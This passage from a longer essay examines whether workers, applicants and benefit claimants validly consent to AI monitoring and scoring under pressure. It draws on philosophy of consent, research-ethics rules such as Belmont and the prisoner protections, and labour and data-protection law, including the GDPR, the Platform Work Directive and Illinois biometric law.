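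A worker can have this kind of moral complaint without any legal right against dismissal. In much of the United States, an employer may dismiss someone for any reason that the law does not specifically forbid. When the pandemic sent office staff home, Paul Stephens of the advocacy group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse told Michigan Public (2020) that tracking them all day might feel intrusive but broke no federal law. The blackmail case shows that lawfulness does not settle the moral question, since the blackmailer was also free to carry out the threat. The law can also protect people where Dougherty's principle would not. The GDPR's test of detriment, for example, applies whether or not the organisation was morally entitled to impose the penalty.

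### When an AI vendor receives the consent

The form the worker signs may also permit the webcam software vendor to analyse and store the video. The vendor has threatened nobody, and it may say that any pressure came from the employer and that it relied on a signature.

In *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, Kiener (2022) gives one reason to doubt this defence. He distinguishes consent *obtained by* coercion, which is invalid, from consent *merely motivated by* coercion, which can be valid. A coercer counts as a third party only if they do not collaborate with whoever receives the consent. A vendor that writes the form, sells the cameras and leaves the employer to collect the signatures is working with the employer, so it probably cannot treat the employer's pressure as coercion by a third party.

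Other vendors are more remote. One might sell standard software to thousands of call centres and have no influence over how any of them treats its staff. Pressure from a third party also doesn't always cancel consent. Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, points out that someone who hires a bodyguard because of a threat still owes the bodyguard the fee. By the same reasoning, a worker who hires a lawyer to fight a wrongful dismissal must pay the lawyer.

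Dougherty explains such cases with the exception built into the Complaint Principle. Suppose a bully will smash someone's vase unless a bystander smashes the same person's teapot. The owner would rather keep the vase and asks the bystander to smash the teapot. The bystander cannot stop the bully and may do as the owner asks. Suppose instead that the bully will smash the owner's glasses unless the owner *asks* a stranger for a pinch. Once the owner asks, the glasses are safe whatever the stranger does, so a stranger who knows this and pinches the owner anyway wrongs them. Under the Authorization Principle, consent is valid despite the pressure if the person sincerely authorises someone to act on their behalf, in circumstances which that second person cannot control. The owner's request to smash the teapot is sincere because, given the threat, they want it smashed, but their request for a pinch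 is not, because they don't want to be pinched.

Whether the vendor has valid consent depends on what the employer demands. If workers can keep their jobs by signing, and nobody checks whether the cameras run, they have no wish for the vendor to film them, so it lacks valid consent. If the employer dismisses anyone whose camera sends no video, a worker who cannot change that rule may sincerely want the vendor to process the video. If so, the vendor has valid consent to process it, but not to train its other products on it, because nobody's job depends on that. The vendor also cannot blame the employer for things the vendor controls, such as how long it keeps the recordings.

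Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, reject the idea that such consent is fully valid. They note that people usually do not have to want something in order to consent to it. If a visitor asks to come in and the host coldly replies "If you must", the visitor has permission to enter. They find it odd that wanting something should become necessary for consent as soon as someone else applies pressure. They add that when a person agrees only because a third party has threatened their life, it would be insulting to call what follows fully consensual, even if going ahead was right.

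Their *partial validity account* treats valid consent as a matter of degree. Consent ordinarily removes a duty, but under severe coercion it only weakens the duty, and whoever receives the consent needs some other compelling reason to go ahead. Kiener discusses an example from Joseph Millum in which a woman will be beaten unless she gets a tattoo at a particular parlour, and she asks the tattooist to do it. On this account, her consent weakens the tattooist's duty not to mark her skin, and sparing her the beating is reason enough to override what remains of that duty. Without her consent, the duty would keep its full strength and the tattooist would have to refuse. If saying yes were enough to save her, the tattooist would have no compelling reason to go ahead and should not touch her.

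Both accounts would therefore allow the tattoo, and both would forbid a vendor from filming workers who needed only to sign. Bajaj and Tomlin think the tattooist acts rightly but still wrongs the woman, and ought to regret it. Kiener disagrees, because she could not reasonably resent the tattooist or demand an apology from someone who did as she asked and could not have done more for her.

Kiener seems right about a tattooist with no interest in the tattoo, but a software vendor is less innocent because it earns money from each call centre that adopts the cameras and usually knows that staff sign under pressure. On the partial validity account, the vendor would still owe something to workers who must accept filming to keep their jobs, and could reasonably be expected to collect as little data as possible. The account may not extend this far, however, because Bajaj and Tomlin wrote about threats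 of violence, and losing a job is a less severe threat.

### Fear of a penalty that nobody has stated

Employers rarely need to mention dismissal to get workers to consent. The Colombian worker who took calls from Apple's customers said she signed because she was afraid of losing her job. The Mac Observer reported that her supervisor had said only that she would lose her place on the Apple account if she refused.

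Dougherty's 2020 paper is about people who do not know what will happen if they refuse. He argues for the *Subjective Principle*, under which consent is invalid if a person gives it because they believe, or think there is some chance, that refusing would bring a penalty, and that penalty would be illegitimate. The penalty need not be real. A gunman who orders someone to dance coerces them just as much if the gun is empty.

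He also explains why people with power leave threats vague. They can later deny having made one, and can decide after a refusal whether to punish it. Vagueness also makes it hard for people to predict what will happen if they refuse, so cautious people comply. Sometimes the person asking does not know whether they intend a threat. A boss who offers an employee an undeserved benefit in return for sex may see this as only an offer, but the employee may reasonably suspect that someone who breaks the rules to make the offer would also break them to retaliate.

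Even if the call centre calls its webcams optional and intends to punish nobody, some workers may sign because they expect refusers to go first in the next round of redundancies. Under the Subjective Principle, their consent is invalid if choosing people for redundancy on that basis would be illegitimate. Dougherty accepts that this is hard on whoever receives the consent. He imagines someone who lends a new roommate a bread-making machine only because a previous roommate bullied them for refusing. The new roommate did nothing to cause this fear but still lacks valid consent to use the machine. Dougherty compares this to blamelessly taking home another guest's jacket because it looks identical to one's own, when it still belongs to the other guest.

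Some philosophers would excuse a person who accepts someone's consent with no particular reason to suspect it was given out of fear. An employer could seldom use that excuse, because it has authority over the people it asks and asks many of them at once. An employer with several thousand staff can be almost certain that some signed out of fear, even if it doesn't know which ones. A promise not to retaliate would help only if workers believed it.

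Under this principle, whether a penalty is illegitimate depends on the facts rather than on what the person consenting believes, so an athlete who wrongly thinks that the coach has no authority to drop them still validly consents to the steroid test. This means people cannot always know whether their own consent is valid. A worker might need to find out what the employer owes its staff before knowing whether signing gave the employer permission.

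### What employers and states already owe

The main objection to Dougherty's account is that it needs this prior answer. Dougherty concedes that it "passes the buck" to a separate explanation of which threats are wrong, but denies that this makes the reasoning circular, since whether it is wrong to use a threat is a different question from whether the resulting consent gives permission. That reply is fair, and relying on a separate explanation causes little trouble in the case of the bully, because everyone agrees that people may not smash each other's glasses.

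People disagree about where the moral baseline lies in employment. An employer that claims the right to dismiss anyone for any reason could fully accept the Complaint Principle and conclude that the webcam signatures are valid. A worker who believes that employers owe their staff job security and privacy at home would draw the opposite conclusion from the same principle. The same problem arises when a state welfare agency stops payments to people who refuse an AI identity check. The penalty is wrong if claimants have a right to the benefit however they prove who they are, but legitimate if the state may choose the method of proof.

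Other theories of consent have the same gap. Hyams's verdicts depend on which rights people have, and he sets out three common views of what consenting people have a right to know but doesn't choose between them. In his 2020 paper, Dougherty stays neutral among several accounts of illegitimate penalties, including his own, so that he can argue about uncertainty without settling which account is right.

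Enoch warns that if a proposal is coercive whenever it leaves someone without what justice entitles them to, almost any real-world consent may turn out to be invalid, because hardly anyone lives in perfectly just conditions. Dougherty leaves open whether social and economic pressure invalidates consent, and suggests asking which parts of their circumstances people have to accept when they consent and which they can still complain about. In *Consent Under Pressure*, Gerver (2026) discusses pressure from groups and whole societies, such as the stigma that pushes single people to marry.

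Some penalties are wrong on almost any theory of what employers owe workers. A manager who threatens to withhold wages that a worker has already earned, or to write a false reference, cannot rely on the signature that follows. These threats are workplace versions of Slander, and the Complaint Principle deals with them easily. But an employer that can dismiss people seldom needs to make such threats.

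## How research ethics treats pressure that comes from circumstances

A company that pays poor people to test a drug usually doesn't threaten them. Those who decline are no worse off than before, but some are so poor that they can hardly afford to decline. Research ethicists have debated this kind of pressure for decades, and researchers often work under rules that don't rely on the volunteer's consent alone.

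### From Nuremberg to Belmont

The *Nuremberg Code* of 1947 requires that a research subject be "so situated as to be able to exercise free power of choice", without force, deceit, duress or "over-reaching". This wording covers the subject's circumstances as well as the researcher's conduct. A concentration camp prisoner had no free power of choice, even if the doctor made no threats. But the Code gives no test for milder cases, such as a volunteer who needs the fee to pay the rent.

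In 1974 the US Congress set up a National Commission to work out ethical principles for research on people. In its *Belmont Report* (1979), the commission said that voluntary consent must be free of coercion and undue influence. Coercion means intentionally and overtly threatening someone with harm to obtain compliance. Undue influence means seeking compliance through an excessive or improper reward, or some other overture.

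The definitions of coercion and undue influence both describe something that one person does to another. The volunteer's circumstances matter only in that an ordinarily acceptable inducement may become undue influence if the volunteer is especially vulnerable. The commission did not say when a reward becomes excessive, and thought it "impossible to state precisely where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins." It also listed a threat to withdraw health services from someone entitled to them as undue influence, although such a threat fits its definition of coercion.

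Ethics committees have had to interpret these terms for themselves, and many members use "coercion" far more broadly than the commission did. Millum and Garnett, in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive* (2019), cite a 2012 survey of committee members, researchers and others involved in research. Of the respondents, 65% thought an offer of payment was coercive if it led people to take part when they otherwise would not, and 82% thought so if people felt they had no reasonable alternative. Scholars had not settled the matter either, and thirty years after Belmont, *Voluntariness of consent to research* (2009) called voluntariness "poorly conceptualized and studied."

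The commission dealt with poverty mainly as a question of justice. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, poor patients on hospital wards bore most of the burdens of research, while the benefits went mainly to private patients. The commission therefore told researchers not to pick welfare patients, minorities or people in institutions merely because they were available or easy to manipulate. It added that unjust patterns could appear even if every researcher treated every subject fairly. A committee following this reasoning would ask who was in a study as well as whether each person had agreed freely. One could similarly ask an employer why it tries out voice scoring on call-centre staff and not on their managers.

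### The rules on prisoners

Prisoners were one of the commission's hardest cases because respect for persons seemed to require both letting them volunteer like anyone else and protecting them from prison conditions that might subtly coerce them. The commission met prisoners while preparing an earlier report, *Research Involving Prisoners* (1976). Those who had taken part in research generally felt free to join or leave. They also said their reasons for volunteering included better living conditions and a good medical examination, which people outside prison could get in other ways.

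In 1978 the federal health department, now the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), issued rules based on the commission's work. These rules, known as Subpart C, ban research on prisoners that the department conducts or funds, with some exceptions. Researchers may study crime, imprisonment and prisons if the risk is minimal. They may also study conditions that particularly affect prisoners, such as hepatitis, and practices likely to improve the subject's own health or well-being. The rules do not require anyone to find out whether a particular prisoner chose freely. A healthy prisoner cannot join an ordinary drug-safety trial that the department funds, even if they sincerely want to.

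A review board must also check several conditions before it approves a permitted study:

- The advantages of taking part must not be so great, compared with ordinary prison food, medical care and earnings, that they impair the prisoner's ability to weigh the risks.
- The risks must be ones that volunteers outside prison would accept.
- Parole boards must ignore participation, and researchers must tell prisoners so in advance.
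- Most board members, leaving aside any prisoners, must have no other association with the prison, and at least one member must be a prisoner or a prisoners' representative.

The second condition is useful well beyond prisons. A prisoner's agreement is weak evidence that a request is reasonable, so the board looks at what people who can easily refuse would accept. The parole condition instead makes refusal safer by separating the prisoner's answer from the decision the prisoner probably cares about most.

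These protections have drawbacks and gaps. The Food and Drug Administration once tried to adopt nearly identical rules, but prisoners who wanted to take part in research sued, and the agency ended up without them. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Considerations for Research Involving Prisoners* (2007), only two agencies outside HHS had adopted Subpart C, and some prisoner research had no federal protection. The ban is also less absolute in practice than it sounds. Between January 2000 and October 2005, HHS's research-protection office handled about 408 prisoner studies submitted by local boards and disapproved six.

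Lawmakers also limited the rules to people in confinement, which leaves out poor people outside prison, including some who need the money more than a prisoner does. Their only protection is a general requirement that a board add safeguards if subjects are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence. That protection may change too. According to Gill's *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (2026), a newsletter article hostile to the plan, HHS has listed a forthcoming rule that would redefine undue influence for vulnerable subjects.

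### Fisher's structural coercion

The social scientist Jill Fisher thinks the Belmont terms miss much of the pressure on people outside prison. In *Structural Coercion and the Power of Social and Economic Context*, Fisher (2013) uses "structural coercion" for the way social, economic and political conditions compel people to enrol in research, even when nobody threatens them. Fisher suggests that people may even join a trial to escape what the physician Paul Farmer called structural violence, meaning social arrangements that injure people, for example by leaving them without medical treatment.

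The idea comes from research on clinical trials in the United States that offer free medical services, or cash to healthy volunteers. *The 'empty choice'*, a study of research in sub-Saharan Africa, summarises Fisher's account that trials can be among the most accessible forms of health care and employment for poor Americans. Walker, Cottingham and Fisher (2018) later studied people who depend on phase 1 trials for income. These trials test a drug's toxicity and side effects, usually in healthy volunteers. The people they studied go from one trial to the next and have little power over the terms. Walker and colleagues describe their voluntariness as "structurally diminished", and add that the way companies pay them may encourage them to get round important rules.

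A review board would find structural coercion hard to see. It might rightly approve a protocol with a clear consent form, a moderate fee and acceptable risks. Other boards might do the same for dozens of other trials, and the same group of poor people could end up testing most of the drugs. Fisher argues that ethicists have to look at who enrols across many studies, because structural coercion does not arise from any one study or from the relationship between a researcher and a volunteer. She takes up the commission's worry about unjust patterns but treats them as a problem for voluntariness as well as fairness.

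Such pressure can come from social authority as well as money. *Structural Influences on Consent Decisions in Participatory Health Research in Eswatini*, by Brear, Shabangu and colleagues, reports on work in a rural community where chiefs allocate land and can fine residents, and where wives are expected by custom to obey their husbands. A wife there may agree to an interview because her husband has allowed it, or refuse because he has not. Brear and colleagues criticise standard consent procedures for assuming that people consider only what the researcher tells them. A worker whose supervisor hands out the consent forms is in a similar position, since the supervisor may also decide the worker's shifts.

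Fisher's account shows why a signature may tell us little about what someone would choose in better conditions, but it is less clear what to do about a particular signature. *Structural coercion in the context of community engagement in global health research* suggests that researchers can avoid structural coercion by paying attention to the social context. This may improve how researchers treat participants, but it leaves participants as poor as before. Treating all such consent as invalid would be worse, because poor people would lose both the payment and the medical care. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* defends the more common view that people can choose voluntarily even in unwelcome circumstances.

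### Coercion that leaves consent valid

Millum and Garnett think committee members who call payment coercive have noticed a real problem but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The two imagine a trial of a blood pressure drug in a low-income country where most local people live on less than a dollar a day. The risks are not excessive, and volunteers receive about $100 for completing the study. The ethics committee calls the payment coercive and approves the trial only if the researchers cut the amount dramatically.

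On Millum and Garnett's view, people use the word "coercion" for two things. *Consent-undermining coercion* is the kind that Wertheimer's test identifies. The researchers neither threaten the villagers' rights nor owe them $100, so the villagers' consent is valid. *Coercion as subjection* means being forced to serve someone else's purposes. It occurs when three things are true:

- the person agrees because it is their only way to avoid something they find unacceptably bad;
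- the other party has got them to agree by helping to make this so, which an offer can do;
- the other party has motives that the person does not share.

A villager who enrols in a study to feed hungry children meets all three conditions, because the researchers want data and the villager wants food. An American student who earns $5,000 by letting researchers infect them with influenza probably does not meet all three. Without the money, the student might have to borrow more or take a job they dislike, but few students would find that unacceptable. Patients with a fatal disease may have no good alternative to an experimental drug, but many join the trial partly to help future patients. These patients share the researchers' main aim, so the researchers are not using them for a purpose that is not their own.

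Millum and Garnett argue that subjection is a harm, but that it does not invalidate consent and is not always wrong. Suppose uninsured people with HIV can get antiretroviral treatment only by joining a study of immune disorders that doesn't interest them. They are subjected because they have to serve the researchers' purposes to stay alive. The study is still clearly permissible, and probably praiseworthy, because it gives them the treatment.

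If subjection is a harm to be weighed against benefits, the committee's remedy of lowering the payment makes matters worse. Villagers who cannot afford to refuse $100 may be equally unable to refuse $10, so a smaller payment leaves them just as subject to the researchers' will and with less money. Millum and Garnett would let the researchers pay more. The researchers could also design research whose aims the volunteers share, or recruit only people who have acceptable alternatives, although the poorest would then lose the chance to earn the money.

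Each risky procedure in a study needs its own justification, however generous the payment. It would be wrong for a researcher to add a liver biopsy on the off-chance of finding something interesting, even if the volunteers came out ahead overall. Similarly, a worker may be better off with a monitored job than with no job, but that does not justify every camera the employer installs.

### Objections from Kiener and London

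The journal published replies alongside the article. In one of them, *Consent, Threats, and Offers*, Kiener (2019) argues that the distinction between threats and offers does not show which consent is valid. In one case, an investigator named Roger threatens to report Peter's drug crimes to the police unless Peter joins a trial. Like the blackmailer in Dougherty's example, Roger is permitted to carry out his threat, so the rights-based test counts the consent as valid. Kiener thinks it is clearly invalid. In a second case, the police are already investigating, and Roger offers to destroy crucial evidence if Peter enrols. This is a genuine offer, but Kiener thinks that Roger abuses his power in the same way and that Peter's consent is again invalid.

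In their *Response to Open Peer Commentaries* (2020), Millum and Garnett reply that blackmail is an old difficulty for the rights-based test they borrowed from Wertheimer, and that their account of subjection does not depend on solving it. This seems right, since they could replace the test with Dougherty's Complaint Principle, which was designed to cover blackmail, without changing that account. Kiener's second case is harder to judge, because destroying evidence would be wrong whatever Roger asked for in return.

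London (2019), in *Freedom From Subjection to the Will of Others*, thinks Millum and Garnett concede too little to the volunteers. London argues that if people have a right not to be tools for others' purposes, every case of subjection violates a right, and the distinction between the two kinds of coercion disappears. Even without such a right, London adds, consent has to be free, and Millum and Garnett themselves call subjection a form of unfreedom. Millum and Garnett reply that a right against subjection would forbid the HIV study and deprive those patients of treatment. They also say that valid consent cannot require perfect freedom, because hardly any decision would qualify. They allow that some egregious cases of subjection may violate rights, but do not say what makes a case egregious enough.

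London also argues that even if a single study is acceptable, a just society should not maintain institutions that routinely force vulnerable people into research. The bioethicist Danielle Wenner complained that Millum and Garnett allow the rich to dominate the weak as long as they pay enough. Millum and Garnett respond by separating the question of what society should do about injustice from the question of what a researcher should do in the meantime. Higher payments answer only the second question. This separation is reasonable for a researcher who runs one trial and leaves, but less so for a large employer, whose decisions help determine how many alternatives people have.

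### When the asker controls the alternatives

Applicants who accept AI scoring to get an interview give valid consent under Wertheimer's test. But on Millum and Garnett's account, an applicant with no other acceptable prospect is subject to the employer's will if the employer wants only cheaper screening. They consider this a harm, so the employer needs to show that the benefits outweigh it, even if it owed the applicant nothing more.

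Millum and Garnett's account of subjection may seem too broad. Most people without savings work because they must, and most employers hire them for reasons the workers do not share, so almost any job could involve subjection. Millum and Garnett partly accept this, and say that some economic systems may be inherently coercive. But they also treat subjection as a matter of degree, and suggest that the degree may depend on how specific the demand is. An employer who expects forty answered calls a day controls less of what a worker does than one whose software scores the tone and pace of every sentence. If specificity matters in this way, the software adds to the worker's subjection, and the worker has an objection to it that does not apply equally to the job itself.

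The two settings also differ in who created the bad alternative. The researchers did not make the villagers poor, and they can avoid presenting them with the choice only by going elsewhere, which leaves the villagers without $100. The call-centre employer created the choice between voice scoring and dismissal, and could end it by letting staff decline. The main defence of paying poor volunteers is that they would be worse off without the offer. An employer who could drop the condition cannot use that defence unless the job could not exist without the software.

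A welfare agency has even less in common with the researchers. Millum and Garnett note that researchers acting for a government may have specific duties to the people they recruit. So an agency that requires an AI identity check for a benefit it owes undermines consent even on the strictest test. American research rules guard against this by requiring consent forms to say that refusing will bring no penalty and no loss of benefits to which the person is otherwise entitled.

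Some deployers, like researchers, control few of a person's alternatives. A small lender that uses AI scoring in a town with several other lenders is one example. If all the lenders adopt similar scoring, a borrower has nowhere else to go, although no single lender caused this. Fisher's method suits such cases because an investigator would have to look at the whole market to find the pressure.

Research and deployment also differ in how long people must live with their decision to consent. A volunteer can leave a trial at any time without penalty, and the trial eventually ends, but a worker who withdraws consent to monitoring may have to leave the job. The phase 1 volunteers whom Walker and colleagues describe are closest to the worker's position, because they can leave any trial but need the income from the next one.

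The burden is usually harder to justify, too. Ethics committees accept some risk to volunteers because society gains knowledge, whereas the gains from monitoring go mostly to the employer. An employer can reduce the problem by choosing tools that its staff also want, such as software that cuts off abusive callers. In Millum and Garnett's terms, the two sides would then share a goal.

### Boards that can refuse a study

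Research ethics uses review boards to stop bad studies instead of relying on volunteers to turn them down. In the United States, many federal agencies apply a regulation called the Common Rule to research on people. It requires an institutional review board to approve most studies in advance. The board weighs risks against benefits and checks what researchers will tell volunteers. It can suspend or end a study it has approved, and the government can withdraw funding from institutions that break the rules. A board can therefore reject a study even when poverty would have led people to join it.

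Most deployed AI systems are not reviewed by a research ethics board. The Common Rule covers systematic investigations designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A call centre that scores its staff gathers a great deal of identifiable information about them, but only for its own use, so the rule does not cover this.

The National Commission exempted ordinary medical practice from research review because doctors aim solely to benefit their patients, while researchers expose people to risk partly for the sake of others. Employers who monitor workers also escape review because monitoring is not research, even though it does not aim solely to benefit the worker. The commission did not address this case, and it expressly declined to set policy for social experiments.

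European law comes somewhat closer by requiring impact assessments. Under the GDPR, an organisation must assess a use of personal data in advance if that use is likely to put people's rights at high risk. But the organisation carries out the assessment itself, and has to consult the regulator only if it concludes that a high risk would remain. The EU's AI Act adds an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, mainly for public bodies and for lenders and insurers that score individuals. Neither law routinely requires an independent committee to approve a system before a deployer uses it on people.

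Such a committee could be modelled on the prisoner rules. Most of its members would have no other tie to the deployer, and at least one would represent the people affected. It would ask whether people who could easily refuse, such as senior staff with other job offers, would accept the same software. It would also require the employer to hide refusals from anyone who decides on promotion or redundancy. This might reduce the fear of unstated penalties that Dougherty describes, but only partly, because a manager who receives scores for nineteen members of a team of twenty can work out who declined.

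A committee would also have weaknesses. If it judged one employer at a time, it would miss the patterns that Fisher looks for, such as whether the lowest-paid workers across an industry face the most intrusive software. Its members might mistake generous pay for coercion, as many research committees do, and cut the compensation instead of the monitoring. It could also forbid things people want. Prisoners went to court to be allowed to take part in research, and most applicants in the PSG hiring experiment chose the AI interviewer when given the choice.

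## Why labour law distrusts a worker's consent

An employer cannot lawfully pay less than the minimum wage, even if a worker offers to accept less. Because legislatures set the minimum in advance and made the worker's agreement irrelevant, no review board examines the deal and no judge has to ask whether the worker felt free to refuse. Legislatures have done the same with many safety rules and holiday rights, partly because of a feature of employment that exists even when the worker is neither poor nor afraid.

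### Subordination

Employees have to follow their employer's instructions, and the employer may monitor whether they do and discipline them if they don't. Lawyers call this *subordination*, and many legal systems use it to decide who counts as an employee. In *Lawrie-Blum* (1986), the CJEU described employment as working for another person, under that person's direction, in return for pay.

A worker can be subordinate and still lose little by refusing. An engineer with three other job offers could easily leave tomorrow, but until then has to attend the meetings the employer calls. Wertheimer's test is about what a person would face without the deal, whereas subordination is about what one side may do to the other within it. An employer that asks for consent could often have given an order instead, so even a confident worker may wonder whether they are really free to refuse.

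In 1985 the US Supreme Court explained why a worker's agreement should not lower certain protections. The Tony and Susan Alamo Foundation, a religious organisation, ran service stations, clothing shops and other businesses. Its staff received food, clothing and shelter but no wages, and some testified that they were volunteers who did not want to be paid. The court held that the federal minimum-wage law covered them anyway. It reasoned that an exception for workers who said they were volunteers would let employers use their stronger position to make workers say so, and that unpaid labour would push down wages at competing businesses.

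These workers may well have been sincere, and the court noted that they could give the money back if they wished. But judges cannot reliably tell sincere agreement from agreement under pressure, just as an employer cannot tell from signed webcam forms which workers wanted the cameras. Even if judges could, the argument about competitors would still hold, because a call-centre worker who is happy with voice scoring makes it a little harder for colleagues, and for workers at rival firms, to refuse it.

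Labour law sometimes relies on consent. EU law limits the average working week to 48 hours, but a country may let individual workers agree to work longer, as long as employers do not penalise those who decline. In Pfeiffer (2004), a case brought by German Red Cross emergency workers, the CJEU called the worker the weaker party to the employment contract. It held that a contract's general reference to a collective agreement did not amount to the worker's express consent to longer hours.

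### Regulators' guidance on employee consent

European data protection regulators took a similar view of consent to the use of personal data. In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board, concluded that employees are "almost never" in a position to give, refuse or revoke consent freely. The board kept this position in its 2020 guidelines on consent. For example, it thought workers were unlikely to respond freely to an employer's request to switch on camera surveillance, because they would fear the effects of refusing. It had the same doubt about job applicants, and concluded that consent should not be the legal basis for most uses of data at work.

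The board made an exception for cases in which refusing has no adverse consequences at all. In its example, an employer wants to let a film crew record in part of an office. The employer may rely on the consent of the staff who sit there if anyone who would rather not appear gets an equivalent desk elsewhere during filming. Few uses of AI at work are like this. Software that ranks a team, for instance, is of little use to a manager if half the team has declined it.

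Moore, in *Workers' right to the subject*, would not allow even this exception, and holds that workers "never have the capacity to truly consent at work". On this view, consumers can consent because they already have money and can decide whether to spend it, while workers must sell their labour to live. "Never" seems too strong for someone who agrees to move to another desk for an afternoon, though Moore's argument is more persuasive if the worker suspects that the manager will remember who moved.

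### The PwC decision

Greece's data protection authority considered a complaint that an accounting-services company in the PwC group required its employees to consent to its use of their personal data (Hellenic DPA, 2019). The company had collected signatures, but the authority decided that the employees could not have consented freely, because of the clear imbalance between them and their employer.

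The company needed the data to carry out employment contracts, meet a legal obligation and run its business smoothly, each of which can be a legal basis under the GDPR. But it never told its employees about these grounds. Instead, it gave them the false impression that it relied on their consent, which the authority treated as a separate breach of the duty to be fair and transparent.

An employee who believed the form could have thought that withdrawing consent would stop the company from using the data. The authority said that when consent is properly used, an organisation may not carry on under a different legal basis after someone refuses or withdraws it. The company had asked for permission it did not need, and it would not have accepted a refusal.

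The company had also asked employees to sign a statement that the data it held was relevant and appropriate to their employment. The authority objected that the company was responsible for proving this and had shifted that responsibility to its staff. It gave the company three months to correct its practices and fined it €150,000, about 0.4% of the company's annual turnover of €41.9 million.

The Hellenic DPA also held that an organisation may use consent only where no other legal basis applies. This reading is stricter than the GDPR requires, since the regulation lists its six bases without ranking them. Either way, an employer should name a better basis if it has one, and should not expect a worker's signature to make the processing lawful if it doesn't.

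### Recital 39 of the Platform Work Directive

EU legislators later addressed the consent of people who find work through apps, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers. Recital 39 of *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, states that their consent to the processing of their personal data "cannot be assumed to be freely given", because they often have no genuine choice or cannot refuse without harming their relationship with the platform. Platforms should therefore not use consent as a basis for processing this data. The directive's data rules also protect people who are genuinely self-employed, so a platform cannot avoid the rules by showing that its couriers are independent contractors.

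The recital bases a rule for everyone on what is "often" true. Its drafters knew that platform workers' circumstances differ, since another recital notes that most have a second job or other income. A teacher who drives on Saturdays might refuse a request for data and hardly notice the lost income. The drafters still made no exception for such people, much as the Alamo court made none for contented volunteers. Such an exception would require each driver to prove that the company had pressured them, when the company holds most of the evidence.

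However, Wray (2026) points out in *The Platform Work Directive*, a guide for trade unions, that no article of the directive repeats Recital 39. Recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties, so a platform could argue that this one only states a principle. Wray reads the recital as preventing platforms from using consent to get round the directive's list of banned data uses. For other data, a platform that relied on consent would still have to show under the GDPR that its workers gave it freely, and the recital gives a judge good reason to doubt that they did.

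A directive also depends on national governments, which had until 2 December 2026 to write this one into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the day before the deadline, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). In Germany, the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, had already called on the government to present one, according to *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026).

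Countries that miss the deadline risk fines. In 2025 the CJEU ordered Germany to pay €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers. Some governments may also use the new laws to reduce protection. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports union warnings that several plan to weaken their existing labour laws. Couriers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has written it into national law. Until then, couriers in most of the EU have to rely on the GDPR and existing national rules.

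### A signature as a condition of employment

Illinois legislators took almost the opposite approach. Under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a company that wants someone's fingerprint or face scan must first explain in writing what it will collect, why, and for how long. It must then obtain a "written release", which since 2024 can be signed electronically. In employment, a written release means "a release executed by an employee as a condition of employment". The employer may therefore tell a worker to sign or leave, which European regulators would treat as proof that the consent was not free.

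Employers can mostly avoid liability under the act by collecting the right signatures. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Latrina Cothron, a manager at the restaurant chain White Castle, had to scan her fingerprint to see her pay stubs and use a work computer. She alleged that the company did not ask for consent until 2018, ten years after the act took effect. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that every scan counted as a separate violation, and White Castle estimated that its liability could exceed $17 billion. The legislature then limited each person to one recovery. The threat of damages gives employers a strong reason to explain what they collect, but the act gives workers who refuse to hand over a fingerprint no right to keep their jobs.

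Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, requires employers that use AI to analyse applicants' recorded interviews to tell applicants beforehand, explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and obtain their consent. Employers may not use AI to evaluate anyone who has not consented, but the act does not require them to offer that person another kind of interview. An Illinois applicant who refuses the software may therefore lose the chance to be considered, whereas PSG's applicants in the Philippines could ask for a human recruiter.

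The video interview act is easier to defend on Wertheimer's test than the biometric act, because the biometric act also covers people who may have taken the job before their employer installed the scanner.

Germany's rule lies between the Illinois laws and Recital 39. Section 26(2) of the Federal Data Protection Act, in the wording adopted in 2019, allows employers to rely on consent but requires courts to consider how dependent the employee is and the circumstances in which they agreed. Consent may count as freely given if it brings the employee a legal or economic advantage, or if the employee and employer pursue the same interests. The employer must also tell employees in writing why it wants the data and that they can withdraw consent. The section also covers job applicants.

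The government's explanatory notes on the law say that, for example, an employee may gain an advantage when the employer allows private use of the company's computers, and both sides may share an interest in a staff birthday list or in photographs for the intranet. The notes add that people are usually under greater pressure before they sign an employment contract than afterwards.

Voice scoring used in dismissal decisions would probably fail the German test, because workers gain nothing from it and their interests differ from the employer's. Software that cuts off abusive callers might pass. The test resembles Millum and Garnett's idea that sharing an aim reduces subjection, but it is open to dispute because an employer can describe almost any monitoring as being in everyone's interest. Even a small bonus for accepting monitoring could count as an advantage.

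### Dubal's objection to data rights

In *Data Laws at Work*, the law professor Veena Dubal (2025) argues that even the European laws wrongly treat workers like consumers. Legislators wrote the GDPR mainly with consumers in mind, who can usually make demands of a company without risking their income. Dubal calls it a "category error" to give workers the same rights. Workers are legally subordinate to their employers, and their main interests are secure wages, secure jobs and dignity. A right to consent is far less useful to them, because in practice they can refuse monitoring only by leaving.

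A law can rest on the same assumption without mentioning consent. The EU's AI Act requires employers to inform workers before using high-risk AI systems on them. Dubal thinks this duty implies consent, since a worker who knows about the system and stays in the job seems to have accepted it. This closely resembles the American model of notice and choice, with resignation as the way to opt out.

European labour lawyers have made similar complaints. At a Bocconi University seminar described in Wolters Kluwer's *Crossroads of Labour Law and Data Protection* (2026), Elena Gramano said that data protection law risks treating employment as a relationship between "formally equal actors exchanging information and consent". Marta Otto added that software uses one worker's data to set the standards it applies to others. If so, a worker who consents to monitoring also affects colleagues who did not consent.

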